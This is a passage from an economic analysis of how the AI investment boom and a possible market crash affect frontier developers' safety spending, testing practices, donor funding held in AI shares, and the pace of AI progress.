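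A better study would record the same facts about every major release: the days between the end of training and release, the time outside testers had, the share of computing power used for safety, and any safeguards still unfinished. Embedded evaluators could collect this information. Researchers would then look for changes in a developer's share price that had nothing to do with AI, such as the forced sales by mutual funds that Dessaint and colleagues used. They could estimate

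testing time = developer + month + β × price shock + γ × rival's launch + error

The developer term accounts for lasting differences in culture and belief between developers. The month term accounts for anything that affects all developers at once, such as tension with China. The coefficient γ measures the response to a rival's launch, and β measures the effect of the share price. If β were negative, testing would tend to be shorter when share prices rose, even if rivalry and politics stayed the same.

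Anthropic's listing allows a simpler comparison. Suppose its average testing time fell from 40 days to 30 after November 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 40 to 34 without a listing. The extra four-day fall could be an effect of the listing. But if testing time had a standard deviation of ten days across releases, and each company had four releases before the listing and four after, the estimate would have a standard error of ten days, making the effect impossible to distinguish from chance. OpenAI might also have shortened its tests because Anthropic did, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

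Internal documents could be more useful than statistics. For example, meeting minutes showing that managers rejected another month of tests because of an upcoming share sale would be direct evidence about that decision, though they could not show how common such decisions were.

### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have more companies and accidents to study. In a 2015 paper, Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that applied to but withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls, so Bernstein used market movements just after each application to separate the effect of going public from the quality of the company. After going public, companies' own inventions became less influential and many of their best inventors left, though the companies bought more inventions from outside. The study did not measure safety, but it shows that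 going public can change a company's research. If Anthropic's safety researchers left after it went public, its safety work could suffer even if no manager decided to cut it.

Studies of workplace injuries are more relevant. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that American companies had higher injury rates in years when their profits met or only just beat analysts' forecasts. Employees also had heavier workloads in those years, and the companies cut some discretionary spending, which suggests that managers cut back on safety to meet the forecasts. In 2021, Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought companies and took them off the stock market. New owners also change management and equipment, so the absence of public shareholders may not be the only reason.

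Companies also tend to be less safe when they are short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw reported in 2016 that injuries rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when cash flow improved. Nancy Rose found, using data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, that lower profits tended to come before more accidents, especially at smaller airlines. A 2017 study by Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam found that product recalls are more common among companies with heavy debts.

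An AI boom could therefore either help or harm safety. Anthropic's share sale makes careful testing easier to afford, but it also gave the company public shareholders, analysts and quarterly results to worry about. The injury studies suggest that available cash and market pressure both matter, but they cannot show which has the stronger effect on a company with plenty of cash and very high expectations to meet.

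Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of competition and concern for shareholders in a single case. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that financial pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing was also buying back billions of dollars of its own shares at the time. Both pressures gave it reason to cut costs and avoid delays, and the investigation could not determine how much each was to blame.

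Unlike AI catastrophes, many ordinary accidents cost companies money through compensation, insurance premiums and lost customers. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was stronger where insurance premiums responded less to a company's injury record. That is troubling for frontier AI. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so premiums could not make a developer pay for most of the danger it creates.

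## Does the boom misdirect money meant for safety?

Without pressure from insurers, safety work depends on what developers choose to spend, what customers will buy and what donors give. High AI valuations affect all three and could misdirect safety money in several ways.

| Possible problem | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Underfunding: safety gets too little compared with capability research | Moving more chips or staff to safety would prevent more harm than it costs, and safety's share falls when valuations rise |
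| The wrong kind of work: money goes to what customers pay for, not to what reduces catastrophic risk | Work on customers' problems grows during the boom while good projects on catastrophic risk go without money |
| Fragile commitments: the money lasts only while prices stay high | Donors make pledges in shares, and hiring and grants follow share prices |

Underfunding of safety work would not by itself show that the boom is the cause, because even a correctly valued developer has little reason to spend money on reducing risks to other people.

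### How much developers spend on safety

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers only one week, before the company moved more staff to safety in the autumn. Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

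Safety gets a smaller share of a developer's total computing power than of its research computing power, because some of the total goes to serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that at least 73% of one frontier developer's spending on computing power in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If a developer used three-quarters of its computing power for research and 6% of that for safety, safety would get 4.5% of the total.

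Past promises were larger. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never received that much. The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 total would be only about 1% of its total four years later. In 2024, researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called on developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use.

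Far fewer people work on safety than on AI as a whole. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical roles. Anthropic alone now has 5,300 employees. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

### Is that too little?

A small share for safety may still be enough, depending on what more safety work would achieve. Gan's model estimates this for a single developer supervised by a regulator. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. The regulator then moves some of the customers' share to safety, especially early on, because early discoveries reduce the danger for longer. Over 18 months, customers lose services worth about two months of their normal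 use. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting danger is lower.

These starting risks are assumptions, so the results show only that extra safety work could be worth far more than it costs. The gain could be smaller in a race, because developers with better safety raced harder in Gan's model of three competitors.

The regulator could take the computing power from capability research instead. Gan calculates that this is the cheaper source when capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, even if customers could later use all the chips it frees. Judging by the 73% figure, at least one developer may be above that level.

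The boom's effect on underfunding depends partly on whether safety's share of research spending matters more than the absolute amount. If a developer's research budget grows from $10 billion to $20 billion while safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, safety spending rises from $600 million to $800 million. That puts the developer ahead if there is a fixed list of problems to solve, but behind if safety work has to keep pace with increasingly powerful models. In Gan's model, progress on safety depends on the share.

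Regular disclosures would help answer the question. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers record how they use every hour of chip time and publish the totals. They think companies could cheat under a basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire share of research computing that Anthropic devotes to safety. Such audits could reveal a large shift toward capability research, but probably not a small cut in safety work.

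### What customers will pay for

Customers do pay for some safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the model, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

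a + b/Nᵝ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the penalty for having too little of it, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is one-half, halving the avoidable cost of accidents takes four times as much data.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can add its own safety training before they all compete for travelers. The provider bears no accident costs, but it can charge more for a safer model.

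Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the savings. For example, suppose extra training costs the provider $10 million and saves ten agencies $2 million each. If bargaining gives the provider 40% of the savings, it would receive only $8 million, so it skips the training, although the industry would have gained $10 million overall. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the provider more, but they don't end up doing so because each negotiates separately.

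In the model, a larger market never reduces the provider's or the agencies' safety spending and can increase it. A boom that brings in real customers should therefore increase this kind of safety spending, but a higher share price has no effect by itself. The provider also spends more on safety if customers pay a subscription than if they pay by usage, which is how most of Anthropic's customers pay.

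Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, but the same logic explains why customers would not pay to reduce it. If extra training would prevent $50 million of harm to people who never deal with the agencies, and no law makes the agencies pay for that harm, the training saves the agencies nothing. They will not pay more for access, so the provider has no reason to do the training. In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents or minimum safety standards can raise investment, though very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

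Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more optimistic that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors can reward careful developers. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and the formula they use for an investor's decisions shows how a boom could weaken the incentive:

value to the investor = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

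λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of $200 million and an audit would halve that deviation. With λ at 0.3, the audit is worth $30 million to the investor. Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low when AI hype is high. With λ at 0.1, the same audit is worth $10 million, so the investor would refuse to pay $20 million for it.

### Companies that sell safety

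Investors have put high valuations on some companies that specialize in AI safety or security. The table shows prices from funding rounds and a takeover in 2025 and early 2026, and the companies' values may have changed since.

| Company | Price | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion, April 2025 | Research toward a safe superintelligence; no product at the time |
| Goodfire | $1.25 billion, February 2026 | Tools for studying how AI models work internally |
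| Irregular | $450 million, September 2025 | Security tests for frontier models, including simulated cyberattacks |
| CalypsoAI | $180 million, when the security company F5 bought it in September 2025 | Filters and attack tests for businesses that use AI |

CalypsoAI's products mainly protect the businesses that buy them. Some other commercial work also protects the public. For example, a test that shows a model can break into computer networks is useful to its developer and to anyone the model might attack. Goodfire's tools might reveal that a model has hidden aims, but they could also help developers build more capable models.

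Safe Superintelligence was worth about 17 times as much as the other three companies combined, but investment in it is hard to count as safety spending. The company wants to build superintelligence itself, which adds a competitor to the race.

These prices suggest that investors pay for possible profits, not for reductions in catastrophic risk. But they do not show that safety work for paying customers took money from safety work that protects outsiders. A better test would sort contracts, grants and researchers' time by whether customers or outsiders would suffer if the work failed. If work for customers grew with valuations and drew researchers away from work that protects outsiders, the boom would have distorted the mix of safety work.

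### Pledges in Anthropic shares

Donors can pay for safety work that customers won't pay for, but much of the donors' new wealth is in AI shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the largest pledges from Anthropic and its staff.

| Source | Value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for grants |
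| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the share price and employees' pledges |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; they may be unable to sell for up to a year |

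Without the founders' pledge, the total was about $156 billion on November 19 and $144 billion four days later. If the shares then fell by 60%, the total would be about $58 billion. The founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the private price in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). It gained more than $30 billion in about three weeks only because investors valued the company more highly.

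The share price can also affect the size of the Public Benefit Fund's stake. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. At $83, the fund's 5% stake is worth about $70 billion. At $124.50, a 7% stake would be worth about $148 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value. A bubble could therefore make the fund look much richer than Anthropic's future earnings justify.

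Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear much of the cost, because Anthropic issues up to three shares for each one an employee pledges.

It is also unclear how much of the money will go to safety. Apart from the pledges in shares, Canelakes lists $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only this last gift, 9% of the $440 million total, is directly for AI safety, and it pays for political work, not research.

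### Other donors with AI shares

Many of the field's established donors also made their money in technology. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The couple invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally, but the stake's value still depends on Anthropic's share price.

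Jaan Tallinn, another major safety donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake worth around $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

Pollard reports that effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, have learned not to depend on one funder. But having ten funders gives little protection if all of them hold AI shares.

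### FTX in 2022

Effective altruists learned that lesson from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's leading donors. In February 2022 he and colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which supported work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed more than $160 million.

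FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants. Some organizations had already hired people or planned projects around the money.

FTX's bankruptcy also put at risk money that organizations had already received. Effective Ventures, an umbrella organization for several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million. FTX's bankruptcy managers also investigated $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

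FTX and its sister company also invested $500 million in Anthropic, about three times what the Future Fund had committed to charity by September. The bankruptcy managers sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. So a donor worried about AI risk put more boom money into a frontier developer than into independent safety work.

FTX is an imperfect precedent because it misused its customers' money, which gave the bankruptcy managers grounds to recover donations. Charities could normally keep gifts of Anthropic shares after an ordinary crash. They would lose only future grants and the value of shares they had not sold.

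Falling share prices can also reduce grants without any fraud. In 2022, after such a fall had reduced its assets by about 40%, Open Philanthropy cut its planned grants that year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million.

### Holding AI shares on purpose

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and safety grants may prevent more harm. AI shares may also rise, giving donors more money when it is most useful.

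Suppose fast, dangerous progress and slow, safer progress are equally likely, and a dollar of grants prevents three times as much harm if progress is fast. A donor can hold a mixed portfolio that will be worth $110 million either way, or AI shares that are equally likely to be worth $180 million or $40 million. The last column shows the average benefit in millions of dollars, counting each dollar spent as one if progress is slow and three if it is fast.

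| Portfolio | Average value if progress is fast | Average value if progress is slow | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed portfolio | $110 million | $110 million | 220 |
| AI shares that always do well when progress is fast | $180 million | $40 million | 290 |
| AI shares that move independently of progress | $110 million | $110 million | 220 |
| AI shares that do well in only a quarter of fast cases | $75 million | $145 million | 185 |

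The hedge helps only if AI shares do well in more than half of the cases where progress is fast. If a bubble makes the shares 20% too expensive, each dollar buys fewer of them, and they must do well in about 81% of those cases. The required share of cases is probably higher still, because the first few million dollars of grants usually go to the best projects, so a donor whose wealth swings widely will achieve less than one who has the same average amount throughout.

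AI share prices can fall even as AI becomes more dangerous if competition makes powerful models cheap and unprofitable, or if lenders stop funding data centers while researchers keep finding better methods. AI suppliers' shares fell in the summer and autumn of 2026, while security incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training. A safety donor who held suppliers' shares lost money as evidence of danger grew, while one who had held Anthropic shares since May gained. Whether the hedge works may therefore depend on which AI shares a donor owns.

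The shares held by Anthropic's founders may also pay out too late to be much use as a hedge against AI danger. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of them, which is after the 6–12 months in which Amodei feared an attack by AI agents across the internet.

Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest. The shares may lose value if governments slow AI down, so these donors have a reason to oppose limits that would reduce the danger. Moving the shares to a charity removes the personal profit, but the charity still has more to give away if AI companies keep growing.

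### Safety capacity that the boom paid for

Without the boom, developers and donors would probably have spent much less on safety. If a developer devotes 6% of its research computing budget to safety, every $10 billion in that budget includes $600 million for safety, several times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of this work requires access to frontier models, which almost no charity could afford to train.

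More money may be coming. Pollard cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If only 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warns that such sums are hard to spend well.

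The ability to do safety work can also outlast the funding that built it, because researchers keep their skills and other people can use their methods. For example, the Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from FTX and was still publishing its newsletter in September 2026, almost four years after the exchange collapsed. This is only one example, so it does not show how many other projects ended.

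Still, the boom increased both the supply of safety work and the need for it. If it brought dangerous models forward by two years and doubled the number of safety researchers, the net effect on safety could be good or bad. The boom has also made researchers more expensive. A nonprofit with $10 million for salaries can hire 40 people at $250,000 each, but only 25 at $400,000, which is about what Anthropic reportedly pays for some entry-level jobs.

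Donors could make safety research less vulnerable to a crash by selling their AI shares while prices are high. A research group that costs $10 million a year could cover five years with about $46 million in safe bonds that earn 4%. If the same money stayed in AI shares and they fell by 60% at the start, the group would have about $18 million, less than two years' costs. If the shares are overpriced, the investors who buy them would bear the loss instead of the research group.

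## What a crash would do to speed and safety

A crash would cost safety donors much of their wealth, but it would also leave developers with less money to build dangerous models. Whether people ended up safer would depend on how much progress slowed and what developers did when money ran short.

After a crash, a developer would have to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raised, and its suppliers would pay more to borrow. The developer would then order less computing power. Yicai describes a possible cycle in which fewer orders make lenders more cautious and tighter credit forces further cuts.

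Share prices could also fall without much effect on investment. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours who warned in 2024 that AI shares could crash, pointed out that hyperscalers' revenues hold up fairly well in bad times. He later thought this outcome less plausible, because spending on computing power had grown relative to revenue and relied more on debt.

### How much progress would slow

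*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI progress depends on computing power. It measures progress by the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while developers' computing power also grew exponentially.

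In their model, time horizons grow because developers train models with more computing power or find better algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need computing power too. Combined with the steady past trends, this implies

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, the pace falls by about 45% instead. At the old pace, agents would take about 31 months to progress from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month. At half the pace, they would take about 61 months.

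Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models differ in size but share training methods. Time horizons rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, which fits the model, but two families are not much evidence.

The model also assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power, not on research labor. If AI systems that do research can find better algorithms without many more chips, a crash would slow progress less than the model predicts. Anthropic told investors that its AI models increasingly do its research, so this is a serious possibility.

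Other evidence suggests that progress in algorithms depends heavily on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, the switch to the design behind today's language models and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more when developers have more computing power, so some of the gains credited to better algorithms may really come from spending on computing power.

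### Chips already on the way

A crash would not remove chips that developers already have. Suppose AI companies have 100 units of computing power and have been doubling the total every year. In the year after a crash, the 100 units they had already ordered still arrive. After that they keep buying 100 units a year instead of doubling their purchases. The last column applies Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

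| Years after the crash | Total without a crash | Total after a crash | Pace of progress that year, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 58% |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 42% |

Progress slows by more than half in the third year, even though these companies keep their purchases level. The example leaves out chip wear, which would worsen the slowdown, and chip improvements, which would reduce it.

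Todd similarly argues that past investment has "baked in" much of the growth in computing power, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances could have revived investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build, which should lengthen this lag. It also predicts that growth will slow even without a crash, because investors will want to see returns before committing hundreds of billions of dollars more.

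A one-time loss of computing power matters much less than a lasting fall in its growth. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its computing power spent on capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get through the period the model covers. The delay is only about four months because its total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post about how safety researchers should prepare for a crash, expects a smaller effect than the table shows. The commenter thinks that without a crash, developers might train models in 2031 with 200–400 times the computing power used for the best models when the post appeared, and that a crash might reduce that by up to a factor of three. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, increasing computing power 100 times instead of 300 would slow progress by about a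 fifth. A slowdown of between a fifth and a half, beginning a year or two after the crash, therefore seems plausible, though AI that automates research could make it smaller.

### Cheap chips for the survivors

Bankrupt owners would sell or rent out their chips, as the owners of unused fiber did after the telecom boom. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that companies with enough money and conviction could buy computing power for "cents on the dollar" and perhaps even speed up their research. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that data centers built around AI chips are poorly suited to most other work, so few companies outside the industry would bid against AI companies for them.

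A bankruptcy sale transfers chips to new owners without adding to the supply. It would speed up frontier research only if the new owners used the chips for research and the old owners had not. The old owners might, for example, have been serving chatbot customers who no longer wanted to pay. Any advantage would also fade quickly, since these data centers may stay useful for only three to five years. Transformer concludes that a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence overall, because it would also deter conventional investors.

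The forum commenter points out that survivors could also hire researchers from failed rivals and take over almost finished data centers. The commenter estimates that yearly revenue of $40–80 billion could support a training system of 2–4 gigawatts, and Anthropic's revenue is already within that range. One or two developers could therefore continue at the frontier even if investors stopped funding the rest.

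A crash that removed one developer might also slow the others down, because in Gan's main model each developer races harder when it has more rivals. But a merger or a cheap takeover could give a lot of computing power to the survivor that cared least about safety.

### Gambling for resurrection

A developer close to bankruptcy might become more reckless. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained how debt can tempt a company's owners to take bad risks. The same risk shifting leads borrowers to overpay for assets. In the extreme case, which economists call gambling for resurrection, a nearly bankrupt company bets everything on recovery.

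Suppose a developer can either finish testing its next model, which would make the company worth $52 billion, or release the model early and beat a rival. An early release has a 30% chance of making the company worth $80 billion and a 70% chance of leaving it worth $20 billion after an accident.

| Average value, $ billions | Careful release | Early release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 52 | 38 | −14 |
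| Shareholders, if the company owes 10 | 42 | 28 | −14 |
| Shareholders, if the company owes 50 | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| Lenders, if the company owes 50 | 50 | 29 | −21 |

The early release is a bad bet for the company as a whole, and shareholders in a company with little debt would reject it. If the company owes $50 billion, careful testing leaves its shareholders $2 billion, while the early release is worth $9 billion to them on average. With these numbers, shareholders prefer the early release once the debt exceeds $40 billion. The table leaves out harm to the public, which neither shareholders nor lenders would pay for.

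In the 1980s, many insolvent American savings and loan associations gambled in this way with insured deposits. But Erik Gilje found in 2016 that American oil and gas companies took less risk in their investments as they approached financial distress, especially if they had bank loans or debts due soon. Lenders who watch a borrower closely can forbid a gamble or demand their money back.

Frontier developers owe much of their fixed payments to cloud companies and data-center owners rather than banks. These suppliers would lose money if a developer failed, but they may have less power than a bank to stop a risky release. However, a developer would be tempted to gamble on such a release only after a very large fall in its value, because a company worth more than $1 trillion still has a great deal to lose.

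### Who would lose their jobs

Before it reached that point, a developer would probably cut costs. In the technology downturn of 2022–2023, several companies cut teams that worked on the ethics and social effects of their products:

- Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022.
- Twitter laid off nearly all of its ethical AI team that November, when its new owner, Elon Musk, dismissed about half the staff.
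- Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, while it was cutting 10,000 jobs. It kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI.

These teams worked mostly on problems such as bias and misuse, not on catastrophic risk. A shortage of money was not always the main reason for the cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that before the final cut at Microsoft, an executive had told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. In May 2024, during a boom, OpenAI dissolved its team for aligning superintelligence.

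News reports also cannot show that companies lay off safety staff first. If a company lays off a tenth of its workforce, including 3 of its 30 safety researchers, the cuts are proportional, but a headline about those three would look much the same as if the company had targeted its safety team. A comparison would need staff numbers by team before and after each round of layoffs, which companies rarely publish.

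Cutting safety work would not save a developer much. Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week in July. A developer with the same share that had to cut its research computing by 30% could abolish safety work and still have to cut another 24 percentage points, probably from training runs and capability experiments. Research that protects outsiders is most at risk, because customers would still pay for secure and reliable products.

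Such cuts would reduce the benefit of slower progress. In Gan's model, each month of safety research at the normal rate lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%. If developers devote no computing power to safety, the figure is about 4%, because Gan assumes that they still learn half as much about safety from their other work. Each month of delay also keeps imperfectly safe AI systems in use for longer. A crash that slowed capability research but ended most safety research could therefore do little to reduce the total danger, or even increase it.

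Some laid-off researchers might move to independent organizations. Transformer notes that after the dot-com crash, startups could hire skilled developers at lower salaries. Safety nonprofits could do the same if their donors still had money to give.

### Would politicians stop worrying?

Todd warned in 2024 that people who had called for caution about AI could look like alarmists after a crash. New laws would then be harder to pass for some years, and cuts in funding and bad publicity could damage the field's morale. He did not think this reaction would be rational. A crash might give the world more time to prepare, but it would not show that the danger had gone.

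*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects funders and journalists to lose interest and talented young people to avoid the field. It recommends that safety researchers point to harm AI already does and work more closely with AI ethics researchers. The post treats a bubble as evidence that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence. That inference is weak because a company could build a very powerful model and still be unable to charge enough for it. The post itself accepts that AI could transform the economy even if its developers made less profit than investors expected.

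*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, another forum post, suggests that a crash could help campaigners win limits on large models, international treaties and a requirement for independent auditors to approve models before release. AI companies might spend less on lobbying, and politicians might be less willing to listen to them. Campaigning would work best if the public blamed the technology as well as the investors. If people concluded only that AI did not work, they would have little reason to demand treaties about it.

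Governments might also rescue the companies. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit from a crash in the long term, which would give American politicians a reason to intervene. According to The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, OpenAI has asked the White House for loans and tax credits and offered the government a stake worth billions of dollars. The letter also says that OpenAI's finance chief called for a federal "backstop" for data-center debt. She later said the company was not seeking one.

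A bailout already has opponents. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) urge Democrats to refuse any rescue and expect voters to reward them. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) objects from the right that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. When President Trump helped restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia in November, some critics called it the industry's first bailout, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Nvidia's shares did soar, but the term is a stretch because a bailout normally involves public money.

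A rescue could give a government power over an AI developer's safety practices. In 2009, the US government made General Motors replace its chief executive as a condition of further aid, and it could similarly require an AI developer to accept outside testers or a slower schedule. But a government that owned 10% of a $1.25 trillion developer would gain $12.5 billion each time the company's value rose 10%, so it would have a reason to want fast growth. If lenders expected a rescue, they would also have less reason to stop a developer from taking large risks.

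### The partial test of autumn 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested some of these ideas. On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell 13%, their worst day on record, and Intel's fell 29% the next day (Lang and Uberti (2026), *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). In early November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers, the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak (Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Risky borrowers such as CoreWeave also faced much higher interest rates.

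OpenAI had postponed its public share sale and was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). At the end of October, it reportedly cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Some investors had reduced their commitments during the sell-off (Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). OpenAI had raised $15 billion by November 12, but *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reported on December 2 that it was still struggling to complete the round.

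OpenAI responded by looking for more investors, including wealthy individuals and family offices, as *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) describes. Several large technology companies also reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts had expected, though they did not necessarily cut it. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale and then, on November 30, announced that it would delay training its next model and move staff to safety work.

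Anthropic's delay fits the idea that plenty of cash lets a developer be cautious at least as well as the idea that a crash forces it to be. The company was not short of money. It enlarged its offering by about 19% and priced the shares above the planned range (AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026). Together with a private sale, the offering raised about $119.5 billion, though at a lower valuation than the $2 trillion once expected (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

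OpenAI's setback was also small. If its operating loss is still about $12.3 billion a quarter, the $10 billion it removed from its target would cover only about two and a half months of losses. The computing power it ordered before October will keep arriving, so even a serious shortage of money would hardly have affected its research by December.

Safety news also moved share prices, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. On September 14, the Monday after Amodei called for slower progress, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were starting to distinguish companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. A general slowdown could therefore hurt chip makers but help some of their largest customers, who would have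 less reason to resist it.
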